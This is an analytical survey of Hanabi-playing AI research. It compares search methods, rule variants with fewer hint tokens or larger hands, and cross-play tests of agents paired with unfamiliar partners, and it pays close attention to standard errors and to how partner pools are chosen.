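Comparing search methods across papers can be misleading. SPARTA has the higher final score, 24.66 in one paper against 24.62 for RL search in the other, but RL search gained more points over its blueprint, 0.39 against 0.24. Both rankings depend on the strength of the blueprint as well as the quality of the search, and both compare single-searcher SPARTA with joint RL search. When Fickinger and colleagues ran two-searcher SPARTA from their own blueprint, it gained 0.38 points, almost as much as joint RL search.

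Testing two methods on the same blueprint makes the comparison fair, but the result may not hold for other blueprints. Hu and colleagues compared SPARTA with Learned Belief Search, a faster method that uses a neural network to guess the hidden cards, on four blueprints. SPARTA scored higher on all of them, by 0.26, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.04 points. The last difference is only two or three standard errors, but SPARTA's small lead is more believable because it appeared on every blueprint. The evidence is somewhat weaker than four independent tests would provide, because the weak, medium and strong blueprints are snapshots of a single training run.

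### Two records in 2021

In June 2021, Hu and colleagues described their 24.66 as the highest two-player self-play score anyone had reported. In September, Fickinger and colleagues announced a new state of the art in self-play Hanabi, with an average of 24.62.

Hengyuan Hu and Noam Brown worked on both papers, so the two groups knew of each other. The September paper compares its blueprint with the strongest one in *Learned Belief Search*, which it says averaged 24.29. In the June version of *Learned Belief Search*, the strongest blueprint averaged 24.42. Fickinger and colleagues were therefore probably referring to an earlier version that didn't include the 24.66. They may also have meant that RL search was the best search method when all methods start from the same blueprint. Their table supports that claim only as a ranking of measured averages.

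The September claim was wrong about the highest published score, but the June score is not clearly better. The reported averages are 24.66 ± 0.01 for June and 24.62 ± 0.03 for September. The difference of 0.04 points has a standard error of about 0.03, so it is only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues have since surpassed both scores, but the episode still shows why a record near 25 means little without its standard error and the score of its blueprint policy.

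### What the extra points cost

In Hu and colleagues' results, the returns on extra search diminish quickly. Their strong blueprint averaged 24.08 points and took less than a second per game.

| Method | Average score | Time per game |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Belief Search, 1 move ahead | 24.26 | 6 seconds |
| Learned Belief Search, 2 moves ahead | 24.35 | 9 seconds |
| Learned Belief Search, 4 moves ahead | 24.41 | 14 seconds |
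| Learned Belief Search, 16 moves ahead | 24.48 | 47 seconds |
| SPARTA, one searcher | 24.52 | 215 seconds |

The first 9 seconds of search added 0.27 points. Going from 47 to 215 seconds added only 0.04.

More training can replace some of the search. The larger blueprint, which trained for 72 hours, averaged 24.42 without any search, slightly more than the smaller one achieved with 14 seconds of search per game. The blueprint is trained only once, but search takes computing time in every game, so a stronger blueprint may be the better choice for an agent that will play thousands of games.

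Learned Belief Search also needs time to train its belief network. Hu and colleagues tried different ways of dividing 24 hours of training between the blueprint and the belief network. The best division was about 18 hours for the blueprint and 6 for the belief network. Giving the blueprint more time improved it but lowered the score with search, because the belief network became less accurate. A fair comparison with a method that needs no belief network should count those 6 hours.

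Fickinger and colleagues adjusted the two-searcher version of SPARTA to take about as long per game as joint RL search, but the single-searcher methods used different amounts of computation. RL search looking three moves ahead took 22 times as long per move as SPARTA, and it ran on 20 processor cores and two graphics processors, while SPARTA used five cores and one graphics processor. RL search scored 0.02 points higher on average, a difference of about half a standard error.

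Fickinger and colleagues accept that RL search needs a lot of computation at the start. They argue that it is still worthwhile because looking further ahead adds little computation, an advantage that should matter more in games where the blueprint leaves more to improve. To test this, they also had the agents play Hanabi with only two hint tokens.

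## Making the game harder with fewer hint tokens and other rule changes

Fickinger and colleagues repeated their comparison of RL search and SPARTA with a maximum of 2 hint tokens instead of 8, because scores under the standard rules had become too close to tell apart. With fewer tokens, every method scored about a point lower, and joint RL search's lead over SPARTA with two searchers grew from 0.01 to 0.09 points. A few months earlier, Hu and colleagues had changed the rules to give each player more hidden cards.

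### What a lower maximum takes away

A perfect two-player game allows up to 29 hints: 8 from the starting tokens, 4 from completed stacks and 17 from discards. A team can't start with more tokens than the maximum, so a maximum of 2 reduces the total to at most

2 + 4 + 17 = 23

Perfect games also get shorter. Grooten and colleagues proved that a perfect game under the standard rules lasts at most 71 turns, made up of 25 plays, 17 discards and 29 hints. With 23 hints, the limit is 65 turns.

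Cutting the hint tokens from eight to two probably hurts players more by limiting how many hints they can save up than by taking away six hints. In the standard game, players can give eight hints before anyone has to play or discard. With two tokens, if the first two turns are hints, the next player must play or discard while knowing very little about their hand. One in ten unseen cards is a 5, and discarding a 5 permanently lowers the team's maximum possible score by one point.

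Holding both tokens is also a problem, because a team at its maximum may not discard. It must play a card or give a hint, even if it has no useful hint to give, and completing a stack returns no token. Under the standard rules, a team can build up a reserve of tokens and use it when several playable cards turn up at once. With a maximum of 2, it has almost no reserve, and in many games it will give fewer than 23 hints.

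### RL search and SPARTA with two tokens

The agents played 2,000 two-player games with each method.

| Method | Average score ± standard error | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 22.99 ± 0.04 | 17.50% |
| SPARTA, one searcher | 23.60 ± 0.03 | 25.85% |
| SPARTA, two searchers | 23.67 ± 0.03 | 26.87% |
| RL search, one searcher | 23.61 ± 0.03 | 27.85% |
| RL search, joint | 23.76 ± 0.04 | 31.01% |

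Fickinger and colleagues concluded that RL search, especially the joint version, "significantly outperforms" SPARTA in this game, but the average scores don't quite support that. Joint RL search scored 0.09 points higher than SPARTA with two searchers, and the standard error of that difference is 0.05. The 95 percent confidence interval, −0.01 to 0.19, includes zero.

The perfect-game rates are more convincing. They differ by 4.14 percentage points, or about 83 games in 2,000, which is 2.9 standard errors. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would appear about once in 250 experiments. Occasional zero scores make the average noisier, and a few extra zeros would explain why joint RL search has a larger standard error than SPARTA.

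When only one player searches, the two methods are hard to tell apart. Their average scores differ by 0.01 points (0.2 standard errors) and their perfect-game rates by 2 percentage points (1.4 standard errors). The claim of a significant advantage therefore holds only for the perfect-game rate of joint RL search.

The best evidence that joint RL search finds joint deviations, in which both players depart from the blueprint together, is its advantage over the single-searcher version. The joint version averaged 0.15 points more, a difference of 3 standard errors. Under the standard rules it averaged only 0.03 points more, which is less than one standard error. However, the joint version also made twice as many training updates per search and required a smaller estimated gain to depart from the blueprint (0.035 points instead of 0.05), which may explain part of the difference.

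The new rules may have widened the gap between RL search and SPARTA, but neither measured increase reaches two standard errors. The gap in average score grew by 0.08 points, with a standard error of about 0.06, and the gap in perfect-game rates grew by 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0.

The variant makes the experiment more practical. Detecting a true difference of 0.09 points under the variant with 80 percent probability would take roughly 5,000 games per method, compared with 190,000 for a difference of 0.01 under the standard rules. With 2,000 games per method, the chance of detecting the 0.09-point difference was a little under one half.

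### Larger hands and four tokens

Hu and colleagues gave each player six or seven cards instead of five to test search with more hidden information. SPARTA keeps a list of possible hands, which gets much longer when hands are larger, whereas Learned Belief Search keeps no such list. The researchers ran 5,000 two-player games per method, with one player searching.

| Version | Blueprint | Learned Belief Search | SPARTA | Share of the gap to 25 closed by Learned Belief Search |
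|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cards, 8 tokens | 24.08 | 24.48 (47 seconds per game) | 24.52 (215 seconds) | 43% |
| 6 cards, 8 tokens | 24.57 | 24.76 (42 seconds) | 24.82 (1,747 seconds) | 44% |
| 7 cards, 4 tokens | 23.67 | 24.26 (58 seconds) | Ran out of memory | 44% |

The sixth card made the game easier, raising the blueprint's average score by almost half a point. A larger hand allows fewer hints in a perfect game, 27 instead of 29, because more cards are in the players' hands when the deck runs out. But each hint reveals more, since a given colour matches on average one card in a five-card hand and 1.4 in a seven-card hand. Players also have more room to keep cards they can't play yet.

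With seven cards and eight tokens, the blueprint would have been almost perfect, so the researchers lowered the maximum to four tokens. If play also starts with four, players can give at most 21 hints. That is fewer than in the two-token game, yet the blueprint scored 0.68 points more than Fickinger and colleagues' blueprint did in that game, so the number of hints alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

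SPARTA failed with seven cards because it didn't have enough memory. Seven cards allow up to 25⁷, or about 6 billion, possible hands. The machine had 64 gigabytes of memory, or about 10 bytes per hand, and SPARTA also has to store the state of the blueprint's network for each hand. A machine with more memory or a more compact program might have avoided the failure, so the result shows that SPARTA scales badly but doesn't show how well it would have played.

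### Later results with both variants

*A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling* (Sokota, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used both variants to test belief fine-tuning. To keep a learned belief accurate when partners search, this method trains the belief network a little further at each step of the game, using simulated positions that could follow from the current one.

| Version | Joint RL search with the ordinary learned belief | With belief fine-tuning | Difference |
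|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cards, 8 tokens | 24.35 ± 0.03 | 24.58 ± 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 5 cards, 2 tokens | 23.35 ± 0.03 | 23.69 ± 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 7 cards, 4 tokens | 23.71 ± 0.07 | 24.18 ± 0.03 | 0.47 |

The improvement was larger in the harder versions, but it was already more than six standard errors under the standard rules. Variants are useful mainly for detecting differences that don't show up in the standard game.

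With a single searcher in the seven-card game, fine-tuning raised the average score from 24.14 to 24.18. This difference is only 0.8 standard errors if the two sets of games are treated as independent samples. Sokota and colleagues paired games with the same deck order and got a one-sided p-value of 0.052, or about 1.6 standard errors. Pairing therefore roughly halved the standard error, which implies a correlation of about 0.75 between the two agents' scores, though rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Even so, the result suggests that testing similar search methods on the same shuffles can greatly reduce the number of games needed.

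In 2023, Sokota and colleagues used the seven-card game to test mirror descent search, in which both players search but stay close to the blueprint. Under the standard rules, it tied with joint RL search at 24.62. In the seven-card game, it averaged 24.28 ± 0.02, against 24.18 ± 0.03 for joint RL search with belief fine-tuning, a lead of 2.8 standard errors. Mirror descent search also took 2 seconds per move, compared with 310 for joint RL search.

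The two tests differed in beliefs as well as rules. Joint RL search had an exact belief in the standard game but had to use a learned one with seven cards, while mirror descent search used a learned belief in both. The comparison also leaves out Learned Belief Search's score of 24.26 ± 0.01 in the same seven-card game two years earlier. Mirror descent search scored only 0.02 points higher, a difference of less than one standard error.

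### Other ways to change the difficulty

The simplest change is to add players, which needs no new rules. In 2025, Sokota and colleagues tested their program Ataraxos with two to five players under the standard rules, playing 10,000 games in each condition.

| Players | Average without search | Perfect games | Average with all players searching | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.454 | 69.58% | 24.654 | 77.53% |
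| 3 | 24.612 | 77.61% | 24.863 | 89.90% |
| 4 | 24.466 | 68.52% | 24.852 | 88.40% |
| 5 | 23.485 | 26.81% | 24.410 | 58.05% |

Search added 0.20 points with two players and 0.93 with five. Five-player scores also differ by how many team members search. The averages were 24.008, 24.213, 24.340, 24.393 and 24.410 with one to five searchers, and only the difference between four and five is too small to be clear.

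The five-player game also has known room for improvement. The improved version of WTFWThat, the hand-written hat-guessing program, averages 24.92 with five players, so a learned agent at 24.41 could gain at least half a point. No comparable program exists for the two-token game.

Sokota and colleagues report that Ataraxos set a new state of the art for every number of players, but WTFWThat still scores higher with four and five. With two players, they compared Ataraxos's 24.654 ± 0.007 with Fickinger and colleagues' 24.62 ± 0.03, which is only about 1.1 standard errors lower. Hu and colleagues' 24.66 ± 0.01 from 2021 is marginally higher than both, so the two-player record has not clearly improved since then.

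Other changes affect the number of hints or what players can do with them. The next table shows the most hints possible in a perfect game, assuming play starts with the maximum number of tokens. The last column shows the perfect score divided by that number.

| Version | Most hints | Points needed per hint |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, standard rules | 29 | 0.86 |
| Two players, 6 cards each | 27 | 0.93 |
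| Two players, 2 tokens | 23 | 1.09 |
| Two players, 7 cards each, 4 tokens | 21 | 1.19 |
| Two players, half a token per discard | 20 | 1.25 |
| Two players, sixth colour with the usual 10 cards | 35 | 0.86 |
| Two players, sixth colour with one card of each rank | 30 | 1.00 |
| Five players, standard rules | 22 | 1.14 |

The version with half a token per discard is called Clue Starved, and experienced online players use it because the standard game has become too easy for them. The blog post *the depth of hanabi* (2023) reports that players who make few mistakes can get a perfect score more often than not with fairly basic conventions. Its author's group therefore moved on to variants such as Clue Starved, a colour that rank hints do not touch, and colours with only one copy of each card. The figure of 20 hints assumes that completed stacks still return a whole token. Clue Starved reduces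 the total number of hints more than the two-token game does, but players can still save up to eight tokens, so it tests how sparingly they give hints without forcing them to discard early.

The online players' convention guide *variant specific* counts a variant as hard if its required efficiency (roughly the number of points needed per hint) is at least 1.33. Both of the researchers' variants would count as easy by this measure. The guide also treats some variants, such as Color Mute and Number Mute, as hard even when they need less efficiency.

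Adding a sixth colour raises the maximum score to 30, so researchers can't compare the averages directly with standard ones. If the new colour has the usual ten cards, the extra discards keep the number of points per hint almost unchanged. If it has only one card of each rank, hints are scarcer, and discarding any card of that colour permanently loses points. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (2017) proposed testing both versions, as well as one in which the sixth colour is wild. Players can't name that colour in a hint, but its cards match every colour hint. A player told that a card is blue and later that it is yellow can work out that it is multicoloured, but needs a third hint to learn its rank.

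Reducing the number of lives to one would mostly measure caution. The game's printed instructions, *hanabi rules*, suggest playing with a single life token to make the game harder, or adding two hint tokens to make it easier. With one life and strict scoring, any failed play reduces the score to zero. This would lower the scores of agents that gamble on uncertain cards, but it would not affect a program like Cox and colleagues' information strategy, which never misplays. The frequent zeros would also make average scores noisier.

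Changing the hand size can have opposite effects depending on the number of players. Board Game Arena's *Hanabi variant* describes an online trial, agreed with the game's designer and publisher, in which two players held six cards each and five players held three. Both changes allow 27 hints in a perfect game, which is fewer than usual for two players and more than usual for five. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that the two-player version was easier despite having fewer hints. With five players, each hint would touch fewer cards, so the effect is harder to predict.

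### Designing a variant

A researcher who wants a harder test can work through five steps.

1. Choose a rule that bears on the ability in question. Fewer tokens make each hint more valuable, while larger hands give a search more possibilities to consider. It is best to change one rule at a time. The seven-card game changed two, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to its scores.
2. Retrain every agent under the new rules, including any belief network, and adjust the hand-written programs. An agent trained with eight tokens has conventions that suit a team with savings, and testing it with two would mostly measure how it copes with a surprise. People adapt their conventions too. In Clue Starved, according to the guide *Other Variants*, a player who uses the last token promises that the partner has two safe discards, because it takes two discards to earn another token.
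3. Check that the scores spread out relative to their standard errors. In the two-token game, the standard deviation of a single game's score rose from around 1.1 to somewhere between 1.3 and 1.8, so part of the wider gap between methods was offset by extra noise.
4. Check that the best achievable score has not simply fallen by as much as the agents' scores.
5. Publish all the settings, including the starting and maximum number of tokens, hand size, players, colours, copies of each card, lives, scoring rule and what the agents observe. Fickinger and colleagues give the maximum of 2 but not the starting number. A team that started with one token would have at most 22 hints instead of 23.

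The fourth step is the hardest. If the maximum were zero hint tokens, nobody could give a hint or discard, so players would have to play every card blind. Scores would fall sharply, but a good agent could hardly do better than a bad one.

Researchers can check a rule change by testing it with a program that sees its own cards. This program needs hints only to pass a turn without discarding. If its score falls as far as the other agents' scores, the change has probably made many shuffles unwinnable. If its score stays close to 25, the other agents are losing points because they can't share enough information.

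Some of that loss may be unavoidable. A two-player hint is a choice among at most ten options, so it carries at most 3.3 bits. The limit is about 76 bits for 23 hints, compared with 96 for 29. This suggests that the best possible average is lower with two tokens, although the limit on communication isn't strict, because players also learn from each other's plays and discards.

Joint RL search closed 51 percent of the blueprint's gap to 25 points under the standard rules and 38 percent with two tokens. If search were equally effective in both games and the best possible average in the standard game were 25, the best possible average with two tokens would be about 24.5. This is only a guess, because search might also work less well when hints are scarce. Joint RL search raised the blueprint's two-token average by 0.77 points to 23.76, but the experiment doesn't show how much higher the average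 could go.

### Objections to changing the rules

Results from a variant may not apply to the standard game, and the evidence on this is mixed. Learned Belief Search closed 43 to 44 percent of the gap to a perfect score of 25 in all three of Hu and colleagues' versions. Fickinger and colleagues' four search methods rank in the same order by average score with two tokens as with eight, although their order by perfect-game rate changes. But the size of a method's advantage depends on the rules. A researcher who finds a method better with two tokens can fairly say that it helps when hints are scarce, but would still need to test it under the standard rules, with enough games to detect the difference, before claiming that it plays standard Hanabi better.

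Researchers who change the rules can also choose ones that suit their method. Hu and colleagues designed the seven-card game to show a weakness in SPARTA, which lists every possible hand, so the game favors methods that don't. This is legitimate if the claim is about scaling, but it makes the game a poor neutral contest. Researchers can reduce the risk by fixing the variant before they compare methods, reporting results on the standard game as well, and reusing an existing variant when one fits. In 2022, Sokota and colleagues reused an existing variant and also reported results on the standard game, so their results can be compared directly with earlier ones.

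So far, few other groups have followed. At least four papers from 2021 to 2023 used the two-token game, the seven-card game or both, and Hengyuan Hu and Noam Brown co-authored all four. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) specifies the five-card game. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models that process both images and text, uses the standard two-player game with eight tokens. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* and *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) also keep the eight tokens. Hu and Sokota returned to the standard rules for Ataraxos, where 10,000 games per condition and larger teams gave them clear differences without a variant. Because so few groups have used the harder games, there is little to compare a new score with.

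A harder game played by copies of the same agent is still a self-play test, which is the most basic objection to these changes. Having fewer hint tokens rewards teams that pack more meaning into each hint, and partners who trained together can do this with a private code. The two-token results therefore don't show whether an agent would understand hints from a partner it hadn't trained with. Scarcer hints might even make such a partner harder to understand, because a player would have fewer chances to notice and correct a misunderstanding.

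## Testing agents with AI partners they did not train with

In 2019, Bard and colleagues took ten two-player agents from separate training runs of their actor-critic method, added the best Rainbow agent, and had every pair play 1,000 games. Each agent averaged at least 20 points with its own copy, but scores fell sharply with other partners, and some agents scored close to zero with all of them. The standard errors in these two-player games were below 0.09 points, so unlucky shuffles can't explain the drop. Four-player teams, made up of one agent and three copies of another, showed the same pattern.

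Agents with no conventions can score higher than agents whose partners don't share their conventions. In an experiment from *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, agents that had no conventions, because they had trained only with a partner that moved at random, averaged about 4.5 points with each other.

### How two good codes make a bad team

In 2020, Hu and colleagues examined pairs of agents and found a typical clash. One agent named a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner, from another training run, took the hint to mean "play your second card". Either convention works well if both players use it.

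Suppose these two agents start a game. The hinter sees a useless card in the partner's first position and names the colour, but the partner plays the second card. Only 15 of the 50 cards are 1s, so the play fails about 70 percent of the time. If this keeps happening, the team loses its third life after about 3 / 0.7 = 4.3 plays. By then it has roughly one card on the stacks, but under strict scoring it gets zero because it has lost all its lives. Bard and colleagues found that the choice between strict and lenient scoring makes a considerable difference in mixed teams, so a cross-play score is hard to interpret without knowing which was used.

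Misread hints also lead the team into positions that neither agent saw in training, where their networks' estimates become unreliable. The k-level researchers looked at games in which agents lost their last life. In more than 90 percent of those games, the network had rated the fatal play as good and the safe alternatives as bad.

Language models may not fail in the same way. In a preliminary test in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, teams that mixed two models scored between the two models' own averages. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) recreates the problem in a toy version of Hanabi with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback.

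### Running a cross-play test

A tester can follow these steps.

1. Choose the pool of partners. Partners from other runs of the same method test zero-shot coordination. Partners from different methods test ad-hoc team play, and Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, call this "held-out" cross-play.
2. Play every pairing in both seat orders, or choose the starting player at random. With n agents, a table with the first player in the rows and the second in the columns has n(n − 1) cells off the diagonal. Hu and colleagues tested 12 agents per method, which gave 132 such cells, and played 10,000 games for each.
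3. With three or more players, put the tested agent in one seat and copies of a single partner in the others. Bard and colleagues recommend this because two different partners might misunderstand each other, and the tested agent would get the blame.
4. Average the diagonal and the other cells separately. The diagonal gives the self-play score and the rest give the cross-play score.
5. Publish the whole table, the scoring rule, the share of games lost on the third life, and the partners' own self-play scores.

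In ad-hoc play, the agent first watches ten of its partner's self-play games. Bard and colleagues ask for at least 1,000 test games per partner, with at least 100 different sets of ten, and the agent must keep no memory between tests. They also ask for a table of how the partners score with each other, because partners that all score well together are probably not very diverse. Their 2019 agents could not use the ten games, so they played without them.

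Kang and colleagues also report the gap between self-play and cross-play. A small gap does not by itself show that an agent plays well. The agents that trained with a random partner scored no worse when they switched partners, but they played badly with everyone.

Cross-play scores depend on what differs between the training runs. Hu and colleagues picked an agent from an earlier set of published self-play agents, and it averaged 20.99 with partners that differed only in their random seed. In their own experiments, where the partners' networks could also differ in structure, no group of ordinary self-play agents averaged more than 17.65. The comparison is rough because they had picked the published agent for its good cross-play score. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses the general problem that a method may coordinate well across seeds and still be sensitive to details of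 its implementation.

### Other-Play

Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, stops agents from giving individual colours arbitrary meanings. The rules of Hanabi treat all five colours alike, so exchanging red and blue throughout a game changes nothing important. There are 120 ways to relabel five colours. In each training game, every agent sees the cards under its own random relabelling. The method looks for the policy π that maximises

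average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a relabelling, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and J is the expected score. If one agent says "white" to mean "discard your first card", the partner may see the hint as red, green or any other colour. The special meaning of white gets lost, while the literal content of the hint survives, because the partner's cards have changed colour in the same way.

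Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder, with and without the extra task of predicting whether cards are playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| With the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

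Other-Play barely lowered self-play scores and raised cross-play scores by nearly 13 points. The prediction task alone did about as well, apparently because it encourages agents to rely on the literal information in hints.

Other-Play allows any signalling convention that treats all colours alike. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", while others used colour hints mainly to mark cards worth saving. Agents with the simplest networks coordinated nearly perfectly with each other, but coordination got worse as the networks became more complex.

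The last column of the table shows how much depends on a single training run. For Other-Play without the prediction task, removing one agent of 12 raised the average by three points, which implies that this agent averaged only about 0.5 with the other eleven. Hu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.65 for the 15.32. That figure fits a calculation that treats all 132 cells as independent, but 22 of them involve the same bad agent. A jackknife is safer. It recalculates the average with each agent left out in turn:

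SE = √[ ((n − 1) / n) × Σ(x₋ᵢ − x̄)² ]

Here x₋ᵢ is the average without agent i, and x̄ is the mean of these n averages. The standard error is about 3 points if the other eleven agents were about equally good. Other-Play's 13-point improvement is still clear, but the 2.3-point difference between Other-Play and the prediction task could be due to chance. Playing more games per pair would not reduce this uncertainty, which comes from having only 12 agents.

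### Off-Belief Learning

Other-Play needs to be told which features of the game are interchangeable. Off-Belief Learning, which Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and others proposed in 2021, doesn't. As Fukushima and colleagues define it, the agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had taken them, while assuming that future play will follow the policy it is learning. Its belief about its own hand is

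P(hand | past moves) ∝ P(hand) × π₀(move 1 | hand) × π₀(move 2 | hand) × …

In ordinary self-play, the agent's own policy takes the place of π₀, which makes the reasoning circular. A white hint means "discard your first card" because the agent gives it when its partner should discard that card, and the agent gives it then because its partner will understand it that way. Any convention can persist like this, but fixing π₀ in advance removes the circularity.

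At the first level, π₀ picks legal moves at random, so the player learns almost nothing from a "red" hint except that the card is red. The agent learns the best way to play on that basis, and its policy becomes π₀ for the next level. A second-level player assumes that the hint came from a first-level player, who would mostly point out cards the partner can soon use, so "red" now also suggests that the card is worth playing. Separate training runs start from the same random policy and tend to arrive at the same conventions.

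After four levels of training, agents from different runs averaged 23.76 points when paired with each other, compared with 24.10 in self-play. The main practical drawback is that training needs a simulator that the program can restart from imagined hands.

### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning also starts from a random player but needs neither the list of symmetries nor a special simulator. The level-1 agent learns to play with the random player, the level-2 agent learns to play with the level-1 agent, and so on. Hu and colleagues tried this without success in 2020, but researchers later made it work, mainly by changing the training schedule.

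Agents trained one level at a time, for 24 hours each, learned to exploit quirks of the specific partner they trained with from the level below. A level-5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. It lost all three lives in 0.4 percent of games with its training partner and in about 20 percent with the others. The researchers then trained all five levels at once for 24 hours in total. Each agent's partner kept changing during training, so it had no fixed quirks to exploit. The level-5 agent now averaged 23.47 with its training partner and 23.16 with level-4 agents from other runs.

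In the strongest version, the researchers also trained a final agent to play with a mixture of all the levels. They tested five runs of each method and also paired the agents with two unfamiliar partners. These were Rank Bot, which almost always uses rank hints to point out playable cards, and Color Bot, which prefers colour hints.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Rank Bot |
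|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | not reported |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 14.46 |
| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 |
| K-level, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 17.21 | 15.90 |
| K-level with the final agent | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.62 | 17.01 |

Off-Belief Learning leads by 4.2 points when paired with Color Bot but trails the best k-level agent by 2.6 points when paired with Rank Bot. Both differences are more than three standard errors, so two testers who each used only one of these bots would have reached confident but opposite conclusions about which method works better with unfamiliar partners.

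### A text-based agent for any team size

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* changes the agent's input, whereas the methods so far change how agents train. The paper's agent, R3D2, trains by ordinary self-play but takes a written description of the position and of each possible move as input.

R3D2 uses a small language model to turn text descriptions of the position and each move into lists of numbers, then combines the two to estimate how good that move is. The usual format instead represents a position as a long string of bits whose layout changes with the number of players. In text, exchanging two colours changes a few words and another player adds a few lines, so R3D2 can play in games of two to five players. One version trained on all four team sizes at once.

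R3D2's two-player cross-play scores were about equal to its self-play scores, which the researchers describe as a first for agents that learn through self-play. With three, four and five players, its cross-play averages stayed above 15, while ordinary self-play agents and Other-Play agents did poorly. A version that read the text but chose from a fixed list of moves had lower cross-play scores, so text input alone doesn't explain R3D2's results.

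The researchers also filled some seats with agents that had trained at a different team size. These mixed teams played reasonably well, and the version trained on all team sizes played well with agents trained on only one. The evidence is weaker than for Other-Play because each method had only three training runs, which give just three different pairs.

### Is cross-play running out of room too?

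Two-player cross-play scores are also nearly at their ceiling when the partners come from separate training runs of the same method. Off-Belief Learning scores only 0.34 points lower with a partner from another run than with a copy of itself, and the best k-level method loses 0.11. Off-Belief Learning's cross-play average of 23.76 is within a point of the best two-player self-play scores, which are about 24.66 with search. Cross-play can still separate the leading methods, since Off-Belief Learning leads k-level reasoning by 0.47 points, or about six standard errors.

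Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, have since reported a new best result for agents that differ only in their random seed. They used ordinary policy-gradient training with an unusually large entropy bonus, which is extra reward for keeping the probabilities of different actions spread out. The bonus discourages codes that single out one colour, because such codes require the agent to commit to an arbitrary choice. After training, the agent takes its most probable action. The bonus has to be tuned, and in Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

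Larger teams have much more room to improve. In the five-player experiments of *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, agents from different training runs of the same method averaged at most 11.07 out of 25 when they played together.

A method may also score well across its own runs only because its training is reproducible. Any two laboratories that installed WTFWThat, the hand-written hat-guessing program, would have identical agents, so its cross-play score would equal its self-play score. It would still be useless with anyone who didn't know the code. Rainbow is a milder case. Bard and colleagues found that its separate runs learned nearly identical strategies, so they put only one Rainbow agent in their pool.

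Hu and colleagues' definition of zero-shot coordination partly answers this objection. It requires designers to agree on a learning method before they know which game their agents will play, so they cannot use a code written for Hanabi. Off-Belief Learning and k-level reasoning meet that condition. But the definition covers only partners whose designers chose the same method. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that agents built for zero-shot coordination do poorly with partners trained by other methods.

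The 2025 experiments on evolving games measured the problem by pairing two-player agents with 40 partners trained by four self-play methods not designed to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners.

| Method | With other runs of the same method | With the 40 self-play partners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 3.96 | 7.68 |
| Other-Play | 14.94 | 13.48 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.80 | 3.80 |
| TrajeDi | 15.95 | 14.13 |
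| MEP | 20.09 | 15.64 |
| ScaPT | 20.77 | 15.95 |

Off-Belief Learning has the best score in one column and the worst in the other. It probably reads ordinary meanings into hints that its partners use as a private code. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* similarly reports that R3D2 scored higher with ordinary self-play agents than Off-Belief Learning did.

TrajeDi, MEP and ScaPT train one main agent with a population of partners and reward the partners for behaving differently from each other. ScaPT, the researchers' own method, saves memory by giving the partners one shared network with a small separate part for each. ScaPT scored only 0.31 points higher than MEP with the 40 partners, and each average has a standard error of about 3, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. With five players, raising ScaPT's population from two to five partners increased its score with unfamiliar agents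 from 6.18 to 11.35. Eight partners gave 11.39 and fifteen gave 9.10, though that drop is within the margin of error.

### Who belongs in the pool?

Other-Play scores almost ten points higher than Off-Belief Learning with the 40 self-play partners, but almost eighteen points lower with Color Bot. A claim that one method is better with unfamiliar partners therefore means little unless it describes the partners.

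The two groups of researchers chose their partner pools for opposite reasons. The k-level researchers left out ordinary self-play agents because they considered those agents' codes too arbitrary for any newcomer to follow, so a low score with them would reflect the partner more than the tested agent. The ScaPT researchers argue that partners trained with the same method as the tested agent have too much in common with it to count as strangers. They also concede that no set of self-play agents can represent every possible stranger, so they report both measures.

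ScaPT's average of about 16 weakens the case for leaving self-play agents out, since it shows that an agent can work with many of them without having trained with them. But ScaPT trained with value-learning networks much like those in the test pool, which may have helped. Scores also varied a lot by partner. The same few partners were easy or difficult for several methods, so a handful of easy partners can raise all of their averages.

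*JaxAHT* proposes a standard set of partners, because researchers currently design their own and often do little to check how varied they are. For Hanabi, the set includes SmartBot, other hand-written programs and agents trained by several methods, and the library refers users elsewhere for models of human players. It also adjusts each score for the quality of the partner:

normalised score = agent's score with the partner / best score anyone can reach with that partner

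Suppose an agent averages 12 points with a partner who could reach 24 with an ideal teammate, and 6 points with a partner who could reach only 8. The agent has a higher raw score with the first partner but a higher normalised score with the second (0.75 versus 0.50).

Nobody knows the best possible score with a given partner, so the researchers train agents specially for each one and use the highest score they see as an estimate. Some agents later beat these estimates in testing, and the researchers had to raise them. An estimate that is too low makes an agent look better than it is. So far they have compared methods only on the library's miniature game, because tuning every method on the full game would have taken too much computation.

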